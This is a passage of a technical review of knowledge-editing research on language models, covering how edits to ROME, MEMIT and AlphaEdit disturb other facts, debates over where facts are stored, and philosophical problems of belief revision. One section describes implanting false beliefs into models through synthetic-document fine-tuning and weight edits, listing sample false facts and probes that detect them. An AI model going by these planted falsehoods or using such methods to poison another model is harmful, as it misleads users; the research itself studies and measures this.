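Hu and colleagues measured the real overlaps using 128 CounterFact facts that all their models completed correctly. They recorded the keys at the last token of each subject and computed $p$ for every pair of facts in every layer of eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model also had some clearly nonzero ones. In the last layer of two eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

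Judging by kurtosis, overlap was weaker in larger models of the same family and stronger in later layers. Kurtosis is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. It measures only the shape of the distribution, so it would not change if every overlap doubled. However, plots of the first layer in four models show the values gathering more tightly around zero as the models get larger.

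The strongest overlaps can be explained more simply by how the subjects' names end than by shared facts. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs had a $p$ of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven included the University of Washington paired with itself in two wordings, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. The subjects in every pair end in the same word or letters. GPT-J's first feed-forward module receives each token before attention has added anything from earlier tokens, so two subjects with the same final token must have the same key there. The pair at 0.13, Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000 sports car, has little in common except its ending. Hu and colleagues instead interpret pairs like the first seven as closely related knowledge, and expect an edit to Mayakovsky's native language to change Bukovsky's as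 well. Edits to GPT-J usually change layers 3 to 8, where the keys also carry information from the rest of the name.

Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. Accumulating interference could explain this decline, but so could other causes of gradual damage.

### Editing a model trained on rings

Researchers cannot list everything a real language model knows, so it is hard to see what an edit has disturbed. Nishi and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer on an artificial world whose facts they had chosen. The world had 2,048 entities and three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Eight relations per ring, 24 in total, linked each entity to its neighbors one to four steps away in either direction. The training texts were random walks that alternated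 between entities and relations.

The model had two layers and vectors of only 24 entries. It recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on withheld facts that could be inferred from their reverse, such as which entity was one step clockwise when training had shown only the counterclockwise step. It answered 79% to 93% of questions correctly when it had to chain two relations in combinations it had not seen. The model had evidently learned the rings and not just a list of facts. Projections of its internal vectors confirmed this by showing the entities on closed loops in the right order.

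To measure how an edit distorts this geometry, Nishi and colleagues computed the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities, before the edit ($D$) and after it ($D_\ast$). The distortion is the relative change in the whole table of distances:

$$R = \frac{\|D_\ast - D\|_F}{\|D\|_F}$$

Representation shattering is a large distortion in the geometry of a model's representations. It proved easy to cause. When ROME corrected a single fact that the model had learned wrongly, recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average, and edits that distorted the geometry more also lowered accuracy more ($r^2 = 0.905$).

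Next they inserted false facts, which moved an answer one to four steps along the ring. The table gives the average percentage-point change in recall on a ring that the edit did not involve and the editing method did not use to protect existing facts. PMET is a later variant of MEMIT.

| Method | Correcting an error | False answer, 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
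| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Inserting a single false fact two steps from the truth destroyed about half of what the model knew about an unrelated ring, even with AlphaEdit, which is designed to prevent such damage. Losses on the edited ring were similar. But correcting an error did a tenth as much damage with PMET as with ROME, so the choice of method mattered a great deal for the edits a user would want.

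Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion grows with the distance between the old answer and the new one, though most of the growth occurs between one step and two. With ROME, $R$ on the uninvolved ring rose from 1.8 to 21.9 and then more slowly to 28.7. With MEMIT, it rose from 1.9 to 7.5, peaked at 8.4 and fell back to 7.7. $R$ also doesn't explain the differences between methods very well. For answers four steps away, AlphaEdit distorted the geometry only a quarter as much as ROME, but recall still fell by 66 points, compared with 78 for ROME.

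### Months and cities in real models

Real models also arrange some concepts, such as the months of the year, in rings. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about months into the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, such as "eight months after January is August". In separate runs, the false answers were one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The ring also broke up in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, but the researchers did not test Mamba's general abilities.

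These edits contradicted the calendar for every month, so some rearrangement of the months is unsurprising. The drop on the exam is better evidence of shared weights, because few of its questions can depend on the calendar.

Distance had a weaker effect in a test on GPT-2 XL than in the synthetic model. The test used ROME to change the country that GPT-2 XL assigned to each of 25 European cities, once to the country nearest in the model's internal geometry and once to the farthest. Changing to the farthest country caused on average only 15% more distortion than changing to the nearest. In the synthetic model, moving an answer two steps instead of one had multiplied ROME's distortion by about twelve.

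### The main reply

Overlap between the keys of different facts shows that editing one fact can disturb another, but not that sentiment classification or grammatical judgment depends on the same directions. Hu and colleagues measured keys only at the ends of subjects' names, and a model could keep its general abilities in directions that those keys barely use. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that general abilities are concentrated in a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, where it acts most strongly, and that edits kept out of these directions largely preserve those abilities. The AlphaEdit results on Llama 3 are consistent with this finding, since the edits lowered locality but left general abilities intact.

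The synthetic model's small size is another weakness in the argument. It had to fit 2,048 entities into vectors of 24 entries, while Llama 3's vectors have 4,096. The small model's facts may therefore have been unusually crowded, leaving AlphaEdit few unused directions. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave in ways their framework does not capture. They argue that an editing method that fails in such a simple setting should not be trusted at scale, but a small model may be harder to edit than a large one.

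### Where the damage should appear

If facts share weights in this way, editing one fact should change another more when the model's representations of the two overlap more, whether or not the facts are related. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) report in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* that the similarity of two facts' internal vectors before an edit correlates with how much editing one changes the other.

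Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test using fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they taught models invented facts and checked whether the models forgot real ones. When the new subjects had realistic names, such as a made-up city called Bergadena, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. When the subjects were random strings of characters, there was almost no forgetting, even after a million new facts. Quantity alone therefore did not cause the forgetting, which occurred when the new subjects resembled subjects the models had already learned.

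The view also predicts that a better algorithm will move the damage without removing it, much as AlphaEdit in two dimensions protected a common direction and disturbed a rare one slightly more. A result from Kaplan and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this prediction. In a related experiment on real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy on facts it had known before by about 15 points. When they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of a frozen earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it had without the penalty. Their test facts involved the same kinds of relations as the training data, so the damage could have moved to something they did not measure. But on a separate instruction-following dataset, the penalty again reduced forgetting, and the model followed instructions slightly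 better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

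## The view that an edit overrides an answer and leaves the old fact in place

On a third view, the old fact stays in the model, and the edit adds a stronger signal that overrides it on prompts like the one used in the edit. The two earlier views assume that the edit replaces the stored fact. The third view is based on how ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate an edit. They compute a weight change that makes the model give a chosen answer when it processes a given subject, with no step that finds the old fact and deletes it.

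If this view is right, side effects reflect the added signal and are weak evidence of how the model stores facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still place it in France because the edit did not change the weights that connect the tower with France. If the edited model also places the Louvre in Rome, the Louvre's key must overlap with the tower's key in the edited layer, but the model may store the Louvre's location elsewhere.

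### Editing where the fact is not stored

An edit that rewrote a stored fact should work best in the layer that holds the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for each fact separately, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts.

The test used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to measure how much of the answer's lost probability came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighboring layers. They then edited the fact with ROME in each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and computed a rewrite score:

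$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

The score is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain and 0 if it changes nothing.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME (layer 5 when counting from zero), facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%.

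These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which suggests that much of the variance comes from the last layer's failures and that tracing had few other differences to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening facts, with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, the same input that causal tracing uses.

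The high scores are a reason to suspect an override. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME still changed the answers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, and summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters should matter.

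### A direction the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an edit could succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. Their argument starts from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model reads "The Colosseum is in" while an experimenter replaces the vector inside one feed-forward module with the vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the module appears to carry the landmark's location.

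To find out which direction carries the information, researchers often copy only the part of the vector that lies along one direction $u$ of length 1. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum just before the module multiplies them by $W_{out}$. The patched vector is

$$a_B' = a_B + (u^T a_A - u^T a_B)\,u$$

Now suppose that $u = (d + s)/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ and $s$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The two prompts differ along $d$, but $W_{out}$ maps $d$ to zero, so this difference never affects the module's output. The direction $s$ is dormant. The two prompts have the same value along it, although a change along it would push the model toward "Paris". Substituting $u$ gives

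$$W_{out}\,a_B' = W_{out}\,a_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d^T a_A - d^T a_B)\,W_{out}\,s$$

The patch uses a difference along $d$, which normally has no effect, to move the vector along $s$, which normally stays constant. For example, let the coordinates along $d$ and $s$ be $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(-1, 0)$ for the Colosseum. Patching the Colosseum vector along $u$ gives $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate was zero for both prompts, but it now determines the answer. An experimenter who saw the answer change to "Paris" would wrongly conclude that the model uses $u$ to represent location.

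There are many directions like $d$. In GPT-J, $W_{out}$ turns 16,384 numbers into 4,096, so it must map at least 12,288 independent directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant directions are common too, and that when two parts of a model both pass on some piece of information, nearly every feed-forward layer between them contains a misleading direction of this kind. They acknowledge that such a layer might instead really represent the information along two directions whose effects cancel, but they find it implausible that so many layers would do this.

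They also show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. ROME adds the vector $v_\ast - Wk_\ast$ to the layer's output for the subject. This works only if the layer receives a key that distinguishes the subject from others and later layers respond to the added vector. It can work even if the old output $Wk_\ast$ had nothing to do with Paris.

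However, the same formula shows that some edits do remove part of what produced the old answer. ROME replaces the layer's whole output for the subject's key, so if that output helped to produce "Paris", its contribution is lost for that key. The old fact then survives only to the extent that other layers or keys also carry it. The argument by Makelov and colleagues shows that an edit can work without changing the stored fact, but not that edits always leave it in place.

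### Replies in defense of localization

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is so broad that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This dispute is about when a direction explains a model's behavior. The point about editing depends less on how it is resolved, because it requires only that a rank-one change to a layer that does not hold the fact can control the output.

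Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing as a way of studying models. They argue that it shows where a running model carries information about a fact, and that where to edit is a separate question. They also credit it with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best.

The results from Hase and colleagues also leave part of the original claim about localization intact. Meng and colleagues did not claim that each fact has its own layer, so they had no reason to expect the tracing results for a single fact to predict the best layer to edit. Their account is harder to reconcile with ROME's success far outside the middle layers, where the edit changed the answer almost as reliably. In practice, Hase and colleagues recommend editing an early or middle layer regardless of the fact, which is close to what Meng and colleagues did.

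### Measuring the depth of an implanted fact

If an edit only overrides an answer, the model should give the new fact when asked directly but make little use of it in other reasoning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this by measuring belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. The tests examined whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true one.

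They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than ten times the size of GPT-J, usually one fact at a time. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 |
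| After the cutoff | 5 | The American government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The facts from after the cutoff are a special case, because the model had no old fact for the edit to override. Many of them also seemed plausible to the unedited model, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising news events, and false versions in which the events did not happen often sounded more likely than the truth.

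Each fact came with a story of several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. They compared three ways of implanting it:

- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and the researchers used the most convincing one.
- For mechanistic editing, they broke the story into single claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
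- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers then trained the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The synthetic documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate, whereas AlphaEdit needs only a list of short statements.

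### Use in related tasks

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of question to test whether the model applied a fact without a reminder. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For the downstream task, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. To test causal implications, they asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities, of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

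Prompting and synthetic documents led the model to use most of the facts in all three kinds of task, though it used egregious facts less in downstream tasks. AlphaEdit did not, and it often implanted one detail or consequence of a story without the rest.

One false fact in the transcripts was that traders unconsciously choose prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, an effect that a fictional economist discovered in 2018. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the model fine-tuned on synthetic documents recommended them and cited the economist's research. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave general arguments for both sides and never mentioned the effect. When asked for a Fermi estimate of tuition revenue from programs in psychology and finance, the fine-tuned model attributed the programs' growth to the fictional discovery, while the edited model attributed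 it to employers' demand for graduates with broader training.

### Resistance to challenge

The next tests challenged the implanted fact. In one, the system prompt warned the model that recent training had taught it something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, another language model argued against the fact over four turns.

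Facts from synthetic documents usually survived all three tests. The warning lowered the rate of false answers only slightly, and the models often produced counterarguments in the debates. Prompting did much worse, and the warning sharply lowered its rate of false answers. Slocum and colleagues report that AlphaEdit also failed under pressure.

Longer reasoning did not undo the training either. Six facts were implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. When it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, it switched between the false and the true version of a fact in at most about 10% of cases.

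Synthetic documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted how well the training worked, with an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most tests.

### Internal representation

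A model could learn to repeat a falsehood while still representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. An implant passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Prompting and synthetic documents did well on this test except with the most egregious falsehoods, while AlphaEdit did poorly.

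In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe detected most of the false facts. Among those implanted with synthetic documents, it missed the ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

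The probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, so detection does not prove that the model represents a fact as false. The probe relied partly on features related to how normal or surprising a statement is, and words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in web pages. Including the implanted true facts reduced this problem, since they came from the same kind of documents.

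### How fair the comparison was to AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit's poor results support the override view only if the test was fair. The method was built to change one object in one short sentence, such as the city in a statement about the Eiffel Tower. Slocum and colleagues had to turn each clause of a story into an edit of this form. They describe a conflict between context and brevity. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other claims. A longer claim makes the key less specific, because the key also reflects the words before it.

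They rewrote the prompts several times to find the best balance and tried more edits per claim, but the extra edits did not consistently improve the results. Even so, AlphaEdit was designed to edit single associations, and here it had to produce a connected story. Fang and colleagues' main results for AlphaEdit also came from models of at most eight billion parameters. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting detailed stories, but is weaker evidence about what happens when an editor changes a single fact, such as a city.

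Two further experiments suggest that how deeply a fact is implanted depends more on the training data than on the form of the weight change. In one, the researchers limited fine-tuning to rank-one changes. One pass through the documents gave much weaker results than their usual setup, but ten passes implanted the facts strongly, so rank-one changes are not inherently shallow.

In the other experiment, they kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, the documents were just paraphrases of the story. More variety made little difference when users asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect reasoning. Edits by ROME and its successors may be shallow because the new value is chosen to do little more than produce one answer to one prompt. If so, their shallowness would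 be little evidence of where the old fact is.

Edits that implant a fact more deeply, rather than merely forcing an answer, also have side effects. Without precautions, a model trained on false documents about the drug Relyvrio could mention it in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data made such intrusions less common, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, although their scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed within noise of the original scores.

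### Recovering the old answer

If an edit only overrides the old answer, it should be possible to recover that answer without undoing the weight change. One way is to reverse the question, since ROME edits a fact in only one direction. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in another city may still name it when asked for the landmarks of Paris.

A transcript from Slocum and colleagues looks like a recovery of this kind, but it doesn't show that the edit had been suppressing the true answer. After AlphaEdit had written the false Kansas result into Llama, they warned the model about false training and asked about the vote. The model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment. It might have done so without the warning, since AlphaEdit often implanted only part of a story.

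Supplying the truth in the prompt is not a reliable test either. When a web search returned the true account, models trained on synthetic documents often went back to it. But when the search returned the false account, the unedited model adopted it at a similar rate for most kinds of fact, so both models may simply have followed the search result.

Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the model for signs that the old fact remained. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original Qwen3-8B processed text that relied on a false fact in its prompt. They were rare in a model fine-tuned on documents about that fact, but still appeared for other false facts. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's activations as well as its answer.

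However, a low count does not show that the old fact is gone. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, then gave it false facts that were not in its training documents. On simple questions, the model treated these as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model, and the lens again found few words about falsity. The true versions of these facts were presumably still in the weights, because the training had not targeted them.

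## The view that nobody has defined what an edit should change

A tester can count a change as damage only if they know which of the model's other answers should have changed. A single edited sentence rarely settles this. Suppose an editor changes Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Lyon, and a tester then asks the model for her native language, which was Polish. "French" is a sensible answer if her parents had settled in Lyon, but the answer should still be "Polish" if they were only visiting. The same doubt applies to her nationality and her parents' home.

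A tester may record either answer as a side effect, calling "Polish" a missed ripple effect if they expected "French", or "French" spillover if they expected "Polish". On this view, many reported side effects depend on such expectations, and researchers need to agree on what an edit should change before they can use its side effects as evidence of how models store facts.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) applies the usual locality score to "unrelated" entries, but the score doesn't define which entries are unrelated. Whoever builds the test must decide, for example, whether a person's native language is unrelated to her birthplace.

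### What logic leaves open

Philosophers who work on belief revision study a similar problem: how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The best-known theory, called AGM after the initials of its three authors, treats beliefs as a set of sentences and holds that the agent should change as few of them as possible. As *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarizes the rules, the revised set must include the new sentence. If that sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from the combination.

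Most edits contradict something the model already holds, and then logic alone does not determine the result. Take the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The following four sentences can't all be true:

- The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
- Rome is in Italy.
- The Eiffel Tower is in France.
- Nothing is in both Italy and France.

The edit requires keeping the first sentence, but giving up any one of the others restores consistency. Nearly everyone would give up the third, because placing Rome in France would contradict far more of what we know. That choice is a judgment about which beliefs matter most, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for making it.

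What an edit should change also depends on whether it corrects a mistake or reports a change in the world. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) credits this distinction to Katsuno and Mendelzon, who in 1991 separated revision (learning more about a world that stays the same) from update (recording a change in the world). If the model was wrong about the tower, then the tower already stood in Rome in 1889, but if engineers moved it last year, it stood in Paris then. Someone using ROME would enter the same prompt and new answer in both cases.

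### Background beliefs and missing context

Peter Hase, who also led the study comparing causal tracing with editing success, supports editing research but thinks its foundations are weak. He and his colleagues list 12 open problems in their preprint and 13 in the published version. Several of these problems concern information the editor never supplies.

What an agent should conclude from a new fact depends on what it already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to count as evidence about ravens. If every raven so far has been black and only one object remains unseen, discovering that it is a green apple proves the claim, but if billions remain, the apple provides almost no evidence. Two agents with different beliefs about how many objects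 remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a model that represents Curie's parents as frequent travelers has less reason to change her native language than one that does not. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

Some new facts fit several possible worlds about equally well. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. It is unclear what probability an edited model should then give to Obama being American. Denying a true statement often creates the same problem. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify the new address.

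People usually resolve such doubts from context, such as who made a claim, what evidence came with it and what the conversation was about. An editing algorithm typically receives only a prompt and an answer. One remedy is to supply the missing context. *EVEDIT* (2024) replaces each bare CounterFact edit with a GPT-written description of an event, and includes a question that the description leaves open, where the correct answer is "I don't know". The stories that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts serve a similar purpose.

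### Edits that make true statements false

The problem is worst for counterfactual edits, which replace a true answer with a false one, and nearly all editing benchmarks test these edits. Hase and colleagues give the extreme example of a moon made of cheese. It is unclear whether a model edited to believe this should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Researchers would like to test whether an editor can change even a model's most basic beliefs, but they are least able to say what else those edits should change.

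Even ordinary facts are hard to label. Suppose biologists discover a new species and someone edits a model to say that the species is a vertebrate. The model's probability that the species is venomous should then change, but it is unclear by how much. Experts may disagree, and if their estimates form two clusters, the average represents neither. Some benchmark statements also have no single right answer. CounterFact gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, while Hase and colleagues found 13 professions listed for him in a Google search.

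### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

Rules for revising beliefs apply only to something that has beliefs. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, so some researchers see it as a simulator of many speakers. On this view, an edit might change what the model writes in the style of one speaker but not in the styles of others. Other researchers compare a model to a database, which would make developers responsible for keeping its entries consistent.

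Later training complicates both comparisons, because developers reward models for true and consistent answers. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) argues that such training can be enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. But even a model with beliefs may have no learned way to revise them. Its training data do not change while it learns, so training never requires it to work out what follows from a new fact. Using a few steps of gradient descent to make the model answer "Rome" may therefore have little in common with the model learning that the tower is in Rome.

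*AGM-Bench* tested how seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, revise beliefs without weight edits, using 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they changed more than necessary and dropped unrelated beliefs. After several successive revisions, they also kept statements they should have retracted. Poor revision therefore also occurs without weight editing, and even a perfect editor might leave a model that draws bad conclusions from the new fact.

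An editor also has to decide how certain the model should become. A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure" after it. Raising the probability to 0.95 may not change the written statement, and nobody knows which of the two better reflects what the model has learned.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues responded by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer to every question. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used ten relations arranged in five pairs. In each pair, one property makes another more likely. Place of birth affects citizenship, for example, and place of education affects occupation.

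From this world they generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, in sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They made the text noisy on purpose, so each fact appeared in ten such sentences, at least six of which gave the most likely answer. Other sentences called a statement true or false, or combined statements with "and", "or" and "not". They then trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

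The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model fitted to the same text. For a basic fact, such as where a person studied, it counts the sentences $n_o$ that give each answer $o$ and adds one to every count:

$$p(o) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1 + n_{o'})}$$

For a dependent fact, it averages over the possible answers to the basic one:

$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school})$$

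An edit counts as adding just enough sentences supporting the new answer to raise its probability to at least 0.95. Suppose there are only three schools, and a person's ten sentences name the first six times, the second four times and the third never. Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. An edit in favor of the third school then counts as 227 extra sentences, since $(1 + 227)/(13 + 227) = 0.95$. If 10%, 20% and 60% of the three schools' graduates, respectively, are architects, the edit raises the probability that this person is an architect from about 18% to 58%.

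Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a rank-one change to its $W_{out}$ matrices, found by 40 steps of gradient descent. They describe the method as extremely similar to ROME. Before and after each edit, they compared the transformer's top answers and probabilities with the ideal reasoner's across 5,000 test cases. In the table, accuracy is the share of top answers that match, and error is the average difference in probability.

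| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All edits** | | | | |
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| **Edits that should change a dependent fact** | | | | |
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
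| The dependent fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The edits almost always succeeded and barely affected other subjects, but the edited model correctly answered questions that depended on the edited fact only 1% of the time. In one case, an edit changed the university of the writer Grace Stone Coates. The ideal reasoner then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer did not.

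The ideal reasoner's answer depends on how Hase and colleagues designed the world. In that world, occupation depends only on education, so a new university overrides the sentences that state Coates's occupation directly. A biographer with the same sentences would more likely conclude that a Hollywood producer had gone to an unexpected university. A locality test that treated occupation as unrelated to education would count keeping the old occupation as a success. The 1% result shows that the edits did not spread along that world's dependencies, but it does not show that editing a real person's education should change their occupation. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models could serve as the ideal.

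Another measurement in the same experiment does not depend on that choice. The probability a model assigns to a fact should equal the probability it assigns to the sentence stating that fact being true. On average, the two differed by 0.40 before an edit and by 0.52 after it. The edit therefore made the model less coherent by a standard that hardly anyone would dispute, although most of the incoherence existed before the edit. Hase and colleagues note that a model this small lacks some basic logical competence and that a larger one might do better.

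### The case against relying on edits

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, question the purpose of editing as well as its definition. They argue that a language model should not serve as a store of facts, and that editing it fact by fact encourages people to trust it as one. Training rewards plausible text, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a well-trained model would repeat the mistake. Substituting a different fact is also not always the right correction. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the premise, and editing it to name a different agency would not improve the answer.

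Pinter and Elhadad also object to the scale of the task, which gave their paper its title. Wikidata listed 107,323,022 items in October 2023, and facts change every day. An editor has to choose which facts to keep current, and that choice introduces bias. Obscure facts are at particular risk because they are easier to change by accident and testers are less likely to check them. Pinter and Elhadad also cite results showing that keeping a set of beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They conclude that editing will at best handle ripple effects approximately.

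They prefer methods with better-defined goals. A model that retrieves documents from an external store can cite its source, and correcting a fact then means updating a database. They concede that retrieval has problems too, since GPT-3 often repeated outdated facts from its weights even when its prompt contained current information. They also accept editing as a tool for studying how models work. Their paper is an opinion piece that deliberately contains no experiments.

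Some researchers have since agreed with them. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) cites their critique alongside reports of incoherent text and collapse, and proposes that models reason over supplied context instead. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that adversarial attacks also steer a model to a target answer with the least possible effort, so editors should expect shortcuts rather than the knowledge they wanted.

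Hase and colleagues reply to Pinter and Elhadad that research on editing is necessary, because deployed models must be able to learn new facts and developers must be able to control individual beliefs. They regard the open problems as reasons to define the task better. Their paper also contains a partial answer to the argument from NP-hardness, which is that a rational agent doesn't spend all its time making its beliefs consistent, and that people stop after a reasonable amount of thought. An editor could be useful even if it handled only the most important consequences of an edit.

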